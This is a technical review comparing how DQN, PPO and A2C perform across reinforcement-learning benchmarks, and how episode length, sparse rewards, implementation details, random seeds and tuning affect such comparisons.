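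An agent that didn't know the next step could limit its losses by stopping. It lost 2 points for ending a task too soon, but repeating the same action lost it 3 points at the third repetition, 9 at the fourth and 21 at the fifth. DQN's forced exploration would have kept it trying other actions for longer. Dong and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain why PPO and A2C collapsed, even if stored wins played no role.

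DQN's lead also depended heavily on how the agent chose actions. When the agent chose from one flat list, DQN's average reward across all tasks was 0.60, compared with 0.54 for PPO and 0.44 for A2C. When it chose in two stages, DQN averaged 0.90, PPO 0.66 and A2C 0.49. DQN may have gained the most because it no longer had to find the highest of hundreds of uncertain Q-values at once.

The tasks were also less varied than real computer use. The image part of the network was a placeholder, and the main results are for tasks the agents had trained on. The agents were learning to reproduce 135 known scripts rather than to work out what to do from the screen.

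### Compact inputs and images

The ranking can also change when the agent sees the same game in a different form. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) introduced Pharos, a testbed that can show the same game either as an image or as a compact list of numbers, such as the positions of the agent and the obstacles. They trained DQN and PPO for 50,000 steps on small grid worlds and for 600,000 steps on simplified versions of *Freeway* and *Breakout*.

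The *Freeway* experiments covered ten combinations of car number, lane length and player speed. Each came in three forms: with no randomness, with actions sometimes replaced by random ones, and with actions sometimes repeated. PPO had the higher return in 22 of these 30 settings with compact input, while DQN did in 21 with image input.

Most of these returns were around zero or below, so the comparison mainly measured how many penalties the agents collected. With compact inputs, PPO's average return was above zero in only six of the 30 settings, and DQN's in none. With images, PPO's was above zero in one setting and DQN's in two. In four image settings, PPO outscored DQN with a return of exactly zero in every run, which an agent could get by never crossing the road. The ranking did change, but that is weak evidence of which algorithm learns to play *Freeway* well.

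The results are much clearer in *Breakout*, where DQN was ahead in all 30 settings with both kinds of input. Without randomness, it averaged 35 to 53 points with image input, compared with 2 to 24 for PPO. Breaking a brick earns a reward, so the agent gets regular feedback.

In *Frozen Lake*, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. DQN and PPO both failed when given images, with returns of 0.01 or less, even on a 4 × 4 grid. With compact inputs and no randomness, DQN scored 0.98 on that grid and PPO scored 0.11. The number of steps and the rarity of the reward were the same in both cases, so the form of the input determined whether DQN succeeded.

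PPO did better when the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. Its score rose from 0.11 to 0.64 on the small grid and from 0.06 to 0.72 on the 8 × 8 grid. DQN's score on the small grid fell from 0.98 to 0.71, as we would expect in a harder task. Conserva and colleagues compare this kind of randomness to the exploration that DQN uses. PPO had apparently become too predictable to find the goal reliably, and the random actions supplied the exploration it lacked. DQN's large lead without randomness therefore probably came from better exploration, not from better use of the wins it found.

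Conserva and colleagues also tested whether *tabular hardness measures*, which are calculated from a game's full table of states, actions and rewards, could predict DQN's performance. The measures they used were the effective horizon, the time needed to travel between states, and the gaps in value between good and bad actions. One linear model for all games, with both compact and image inputs, explained only 9% of the variation in DQN's results. Separate models for each kind of input explained about 60% with compact inputs and 30% with images. They conclude that these measures are poor predictors on their own, and that the form of the input is often a more important source of difficulty.

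This seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that the effective horizon predicts training time well, but the two groups asked different questions. Laidlaw and colleagues gave the agent only one kind of input in each game and compared training times for the games it solved. Conserva and colleagues varied the input and included the failures. By using a single model, they also assumed that switching to images has the same effect everywhere, although images hurt DQN in the simple grids and helped it in *Freeway* and *Breakout*. That assumption explains some of the poor fit. Still, a measure that ignores the input can't explain why DQN solves *Frozen Lake* with one form of input and fails with the other.

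### Cyber defence: PPO wins, but DQN has almost no memory

PPO did much better in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025). The agents defended a simulated company network against an attacker by analysing, repairing, patching or disconnecting computers. They received a reward at every step, so this was not a sparse-reward task either. In the original simulator, the reward was always zero or negative.

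The researchers tried 162 combinations of settings for PPO and three times as many (486) for DQN, running each combination five times. The best version of PPO still did better, with an average reward of −48.5 over the last ten of 150 training episodes, compared with −107.7 for the best version of DQN.

However, the search didn't try a buffer large enough to make replay useful for DQN. The buffer held 100, 200 or 300 steps, compared with 100,000 in BRIDGE. The PPO agent's episodes had 32 steps, and if DQN's were the same length, even the largest buffer held only about nine episodes. Two of the three best DQN versions used that largest size, so a bigger buffer might have helped. PPO reused its data far more than it usually does, making 30 passes over each batch.

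The runs were also short, at 150 episodes of 32 steps each. That is 4,800 steps, about a thousandth of the training in BRIDGE. Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may not have finished learning. Their result is good evidence that PPO learned faster with these settings, but we can't tell from it how an ordinary DQN would compare after longer training.

### Task features that seem to decide the ranking

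**Game length** doesn't favour the same algorithm in every task. BRIDGE includes versions of *Freeway* and *Pong* that differ only in the number of steps, so they show the effect of length more directly than two unrelated games would. The table shows how many training steps each algorithm needed to find an optimal policy.

| Game and length | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, 20 steps | 2,000 | 3,000 |
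| *Freeway*, 30 steps | 150,000 | 56,000 |
| *Freeway*, 50 steps | 329,000 | 40,000 |
| *Freeway*, 70 steps | 1.14 million | 185,000 |
| *Freeway*, 100 steps | not solved | not solved |
| *Freeway*, 200 steps | not solved | 2.88 million |
| *Pong*, 20 steps | 55,000 | 19,000 |
| *Pong*, 40 steps | 493,000 | 338,000 |
| *Pong*, 50 steps | not solved | 1.03 million |
| *Pong*, 70 steps | not solved | not solved |

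In *Freeway*, PPO was slightly faster at 20 steps, but DQN was about six times faster at 70. This fits the view that long episodes make policy gradients noisy, and goes against the prediction that DQN would fall behind as errors accumulated. But these games are far shorter than the combination locks in which DQN's errors became severe. In the attacker-defender game, which never lasted more than 15 turns, PPO handled extra length better.

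DQN solved the 200-step version of *Freeway* but not the 100-step version. The upper bound on the effective horizon is also lower for the longer game, about 30 compared with 55, so adding steps doesn't always make an optimal policy harder to find.

**Chance** seems to matter more. When Laidlaw and colleagues later modified the BRIDGE games so that actions sometimes repeated, PPO solved 96 and DQN 76, which reversed the ranking. Repeating the actions from a stored win will work again in a deterministic game, but with chance involved, the win may have been luck. Because DQN trains towards the highest estimate, it can overestimate the value of lucky actions. Chance doesn't always favour PPO, however, since DQN stayed ahead in every randomized version of *Breakout* in Pharos.

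PPO seems to have an advantage over DQN when **mistakes are fatal**. In two families of MiniGrid worlds in BRIDGE, the agent must find its way through gaps in a series of barriers. The barriers are walls in one family and lava, which ends the episode, in the other. With a single barrier, changing the wall to lava increased DQN's training time from 234,000 steps to 1.8 million, but PPO's only from 77,000 to 126,000. With two barriers, DQN's time rose about sevenfold and PPO's threefold. The bound on the effective horizon barely changed in the single-barrier world, from 3.6 to 3.7, so it doesn't explain DQN's slowdown there. DQN probably slowed more because it explores as much beside the lava as anywhere else, while PPO can learn to explore less there.

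PPO's ability to adjust its own randomness can also hurt it in tasks that need more exploration, such as *Frozen Lake*. PPO may settle on a poor policy before it has found the goal often enough, while DQN keeps exploring on a fixed schedule regardless of what it has learned.

The rarity of rewards seems to determine whether either algorithm succeeds, more than which one does better. The upper bound on the effective horizon was at most 7.9 in the 25 MiniGrid worlds that both solved, and at least 9.1 in the six that neither solved. Replay can't help DQN in those six worlds until it has a win to store.

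## Do the comparisons isolate length and sparsity?

BRIDGE's 20-step and 200-step versions of *Freeway* have the same rules and differ only in when the episode ends. Comparisons of length are rarely this clean, but the number of training episodes also changed. Both versions had a budget of 5 million steps, enough for 250,000 episodes of the short game but only 25,000 of the long one. Most experiments change much more when they lengthen a game, so a drop in scores may not be due to length itself.

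### What else a longer game changes

A budget of one million steps allows 100,000 episodes of 10 steps, or 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If random play won one episode in a thousand in both games, it would win about 100 times in the short game but only once on average in the long game, with a 37% chance of never winning. On a graph of success against length, success would drop sharply, even though an episode of the long game is no harder to win.

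Several other settings also count steps, so they change their meaning when only the length changes.

| Same settings in both games | 10-step game | 1,000-step game |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in a budget of 1 million steps | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes before DQN's exploration reaches its minimum, if that takes 100,000 steps | 10,000 | 100 |
| Episodes in a 100,000-step replay buffer | 10,000 | 100 |
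| Episodes in a 2,048-step PPO batch | about 205 | about 2 |
| Value at the first step of a final reward of 1, with γ = 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.00004 |

Giving both games the same number of episodes doesn't solve this, because the agent in the long game would then get 100 times as many steps and, in most implementations, 100 times as many updates. Training is measured in episodes in the theorems on horizon but nearly always in steps in deep reinforcement learning experiments, so the two kinds of results can differ on whether a longer game is harder and both be correct.

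The discount factor poses a similar dilemma. To keep the final reward worth 0.91 at the start of the 1,000-step game, an experimenter would have to raise γ to about 0.9999. The higher γ lets errors in learned values add up over many more steps, and the best γ depends on both the game's length and where its rewards are.

Longer games usually have more states too. In the attacker-defender game, the number of positions grows faster than exponentially with K, and each extra level gives the attacker another action.

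### Changing one property at a time

Rajan and colleagues tested the effects of reward delay, sequence length and reward density separately, using MDP Playground's setting for each. The agent has eight actions, one leading to each of the eight states. It earns a reward of 1 for visiting certain states in a set order. The delay test covered five delays with ten seeds each, and a complete DQN run took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop.

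They tested DQN, Rainbow and A3C, the asynchronous predecessor of A2C. They also tested A3C with a *recurrent network*, which gives the agent a memory by carrying information from one step to the next.

| Change | DQN | Rainbow | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer delay | Worse | Worse, but somewhat less so than DQN | Worse, and more so than DQN or Rainbow |
| Longer sequence | Much worse | Much worse, but clearly ahead of DQN | Much worse |
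| Lower density | Still learned | Still learned | Worse without memory, better with it |

Having few rewarded sequences had little effect on DQN and Rainbow, but delays and longer sequences clearly hurt their performance. Changing all three at once and calling the result "sparsity" would have hidden this difference.

A3C's result is odd. Plain A3C did better when more sequences earned a reward, but A3C with memory did worse. Rajan and colleagues suggest that plain A3C benefited because it explored poorly. Their other results support this, because A3C often scored better in evaluation after training in a version that sometimes moved it to a random state. They suggest that A3C with memory may have had more difficulty settling on one rewarded state when there were many, but say the behaviour needs more investigation.

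The delay setting also changes what the agent needs to know. The agent sees only its current state, but with a delay of four steps, its current reward depends on where it was four steps ago. The same action in the same state can therefore bring a reward of 1 at one time and 0 at another. Rajan and colleagues note that the agent would need to see its recent history to play optimally. In the corridor, the agent needs to know only its position, however late the reward comes.

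A longer delay probably makes rewards rarer too. Two of the eight states end the episode, so an agent moving at random enters one of them on a quarter of its moves. The published pseudocode pays a delayed reward only if the episode is still running when the reward is due. With a delay of eight steps, such an agent would miss 90% of the rewards it had earned, because the episode has a 10% chance of lasting another eight steps.

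DQN and Rainbow trained for 20,000 steps, while A3C trained for 150,000 because it learned more slowly. Rajan and colleagues tuned DQN by hand on the basic version of the task, without delays or sequences, so some of the decline at longer delays may come from settings that didn't suit the delayed tasks.

They also added delays to four Atari games. Scores fell most in *Qbert* and often not at all in *Breakout*, perhaps because *Breakout* already has long delays between moving the paddle and hitting a brick. Adding the same delay to two games therefore doesn't make them harder by the same amount.

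### Robot tasks stretched tenfold

In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) took four robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill simulator and made their horizons ten times longer, as happens when a controller makes more decisions per second. They trained PPO with a fixed budget of steps for each task.

PPO succeeded in 0.0% of attempts at the step count chosen for measuring early success, but it averaged 7.2% over the whole of training, so it did succeed sometimes. A zero at one checkpoint can be misleading. In a separate experiment with weaker reward functions and six seeds, PPO scored 0.0% on one cube-lifting task after 9.9 million steps but averaged 59.6% over all of training, so it must have learned the task later.

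Stretching a task leaves its goal and objects unchanged, so the drop doesn't come from a larger game. But a fixed training budget may allow only a tenth as many attempts. Random exploration may also cover less ground. If each step moves the arm a tenth as far, ten times as many random steps take it only about a third as far from its starting point, because many of the movements cancel out.

Moroncelli and colleagues also gave PPO occasional hints from a pretrained model that converts images and instructions into robot movements. With hints from a model that could do the tasks itself about 40% of the time, PPO's success rate at the checkpoint rose from 0.0% to 40.3%. The experiment is good evidence that PPO struggles when tasks get longer but the training budget stays the same. However, hints help with both exploration and credit assignment, as the shaped rewards in MiniGrid do, so the improvement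 doesn't show which of the two caused the difficulty.

### When the algorithm's name hides the cause

In bsuite's memory test, the agent sees a signal of +1 or −1 on the first step and must choose the matching action on the last. Random play chooses correctly half the time however long the game is, and the reward comes immediately after the action that decides it. Lengthening the game therefore changes only how long the agent must remember the signal.

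Osband and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes at lengths of up to 100 steps. A2C did well up to 30 steps and was no better than guessing beyond that. DQN learned nothing at any length above one step. One might conclude from the scores alone that policy-gradient methods handle long games better than value-based methods, up to about 30 steps.

Both halves of that conclusion would be wrong. DQN had no way to remember the signal because, unlike this A2C, it had no recurrent network. A2C's limit came from training its recurrent network on stretches of 30 steps, so no update could connect the signal with a choice made much later. A fair comparison would give both algorithms the same memory.

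Rajan and colleagues found another case when they ran bsuite's agents in MDP Playground. DQN's score rose in proportion to reward density, while the other agents' scores did not. This DQN explored at a fixed rate, whereas the other agents explored less as training went on. Rajan and colleagues believe the fixed rate was too low early in training and too high later. Their own DQN, which reduced its exploration to 1% over the first tenth of training, learned well at low densities. The bsuite DQN's sensitivity to sparse rewards therefore probably came from its exploration schedule rather than from learning Q-values.

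Sometimes the cause is a bug. In one version of a popular software library, Rainbow learned nothing on Atari, although DQN did learn. Rajan and colleagues switched off Rainbow's additions one at a time and found that the component that adds noise to the network's weights was broken.

### Which settings separate PPO from A2C

PPO and A2C differ only in their settings, so here the name hides a whole list of possible causes. Huang and colleagues had to change seven things to make PPO reproduce A2C exactly:

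- the optimizer
- the learning rate
- the number of steps per batch
- the parameter λ, which controls how much the advantages rely on the critic
- the number of passes over each batch, and its division into chunks
- the rescaling of advantages
- the clipping of the critic's updates

The number of steps per batch and λ determine how far back a reward can affect earlier steps in a single update, so they matter directly in long games. The other five settings have no obvious connection with length. Any mix of these settings is also a valid version of PPO, so an experimenter could change them one at a time to find out which ones help.

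Huang and four of the same co-authors listed 37 implementation details of PPO in a separate 2022 article. Logan Engstrom and colleagues had already found that details like these accounted for most of PPO's improvement over its predecessor, TRPO.

### Five versions of PPO

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested how much implementation details matter. They ran PPO from five widely used libraries on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five seeds per game. Three of the libraries beat the human benchmark in half of their runs, and the other two in fewer than 15%.

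The three better versions still differed from one another in nine games, partly because of episode length. OpenAI's Baselines let episodes run past 108,000 frames (half an hour of play), while the other two stopped them there. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit, its average score in *Atlantis* fell from 2.1 million to 850,000, in line with the others, and its score in *Tennis* rose from −14.2 to −3.9. The limit explained three of the nine differences.

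Some of the nine differences may be due to chance. With 56 games and a 5% threshold for each, we would expect about three false alarms even if the versions were identical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests adjusting for this when a study makes many comparisons. One standard adjustment divides the threshold by the number of tests, and only four of the nine differences would pass the stricter threshold. One of those four, in *Chopper Command*, is very large and still unexplained. Baselines averaged 841 points, while the other two averaged 5,519 and 6,057.

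Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of an older study of DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, using a different implementation. Two of the study's three conclusions no longer held. But all five implementations of PPO failed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the finding that PPO struggles when random play almost never earns a reward doesn't depend on the implementation.

The attacker-defender comparison used the Baselines library for all three algorithms, so the differences in their results may partly reflect how well the library implements each one.

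### What three seeds can show

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how much results can depend on the seed. In their most surprising result, recounted in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

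Three seeds per algorithm can establish little. If two algorithms are equally good and each gets three runs, there is a 10% chance that every run of one will outscore every run of the other. Even that result therefore misses the usual 5% standard if we look only at which runs scored higher.

| Seeds per algorithm | Chance of a perfect sweep between equal algorithms | Margin of error, in standard deviations |
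|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.7 |
| 20 | close to zero | 0.5 |

The last column is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for one algorithm's average score, calculated with Student's t-distribution. The standard deviation is how much scores typically vary between runs.

Three seeds can be enough when the gap between methods is very large. *MLToolBench* (2026) compared two ways of training a language-model agent, with three seeds each. One succeeded in 68.0% to 69.2% of its tests and the other in 46.8% to 48.8%. A gap of 21 points is hard to attribute to chance when runs of the same method differ by at most 2 points.

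Small gaps need far more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, uses the standard formula for the number of seeds per method. With the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Turned around, the formula implies that three seeds can reliably detect only differences of more than about 2.3 standard deviations.

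Sparse rewards make this worse because runs tend to either succeed or fail completely. If each run has an even chance of finding the reward in time, three runs will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time. The estimated spread is then close to zero, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *CRAX* when they ran PPO and seven algorithms with safety constraints on eight simulated robot tasks, using 20 seeds. With three seeds, the average margin of error was about 40% of the score, and the ranking of the algorithms was unclear for most of training. With five seeds, the margin fell to 22%. On two tasks, though, the margin was smaller with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores.

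Consistent results across many settings can partly make up for few seeds, as with A2C's poor results in the attacker-defender game. If PPO, A2C and DQN were equally good, the chance of A2C coming last in five separate settings in a row would be 1 in 243.

### Averages over many games

Agarwal and colleagues built on this idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They recommend estimating uncertainty for a whole set of games at once with a *stratified bootstrap*, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in DQN. For each game, a program draws at random from the actual runs, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the game originally had. It then calculates the overall score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of those scores form the confidence interval. They found that the intervals are too narrow with only three runs per game.

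For the overall score, they recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. One game with an enormous score can't dominate it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to give a precise result.

The interquartile mean is less suitable for studying sparse rewards, because it may drop the hardest games. For example, two algorithms might both score 0.6 on six games, while on two other games with very rare rewards, one scores 1 on both and the other scores 0. Their ordinary means are 0.70 and 0.45, but their interquartile means are both 0.6. A study of difficulty should therefore report results separately for each level of difficulty, as Raghu and colleagues did for each value of K and φ.

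### Unequal tuning

More seeds don't make a comparison fair if one algorithm has better settings. Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026), in *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, trained PPO with 13 learning rates on three simple tasks, with ten seeds for each combination. Low rates slowed learning, high rates made it collapse, and rates in between gave the best results. If an experimenter tries only one learning rate for PPO and one for DQN, a difference in their results may therefore come from the learning rates rather than the algorithms.

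*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to describe how they tuned their method and to tune the baselines in the same way. Researchers studying game length must also decide whether to tune again at each length. If they tune only on the short game, as Rajan and colleagues did on their basic task, the results show how well those settings carry over to longer games. Tuning at every length would show what the algorithm can achieve, but takes much more computation.

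Heavy tuning also makes the best setting look better than it is. If all 13 learning rates were equally good, the one with the highest score would still, on average, look about 1.7 standard errors better than it was. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work is better, mostly where training takes little compute. Tomilin and colleagues could run 20 seeds because their simulator is up to 200 times faster than comparable ones, and they used ten for their main results. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues also used ten and reported medians and the spread between runs. Wang and colleagues used ten seeds per condition in their MiniGrid study, and Moroncelli and colleagues gave bootstrap intervals for their six seeds.

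Other studies still use very few runs. In 2025, Dong and colleagues ranked DQN, PPO and A2C on desktop tasks with three runs per version. In 2026, Wei and colleagues trained language models with only one run per batch size. *What Broke & Why* says that almost nobody runs the hundred or so seeds needed to detect a 2-point gain.

Researchers have also been slow to stop treating different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that did this, 16 of them from two major conferences in 2023. Running more seeds can't correct this kind of mistake. With twenty seeds, A2C's lead over DQN on bsuite's memory test would have looked more certain, but the recurrent network would still have caused it.
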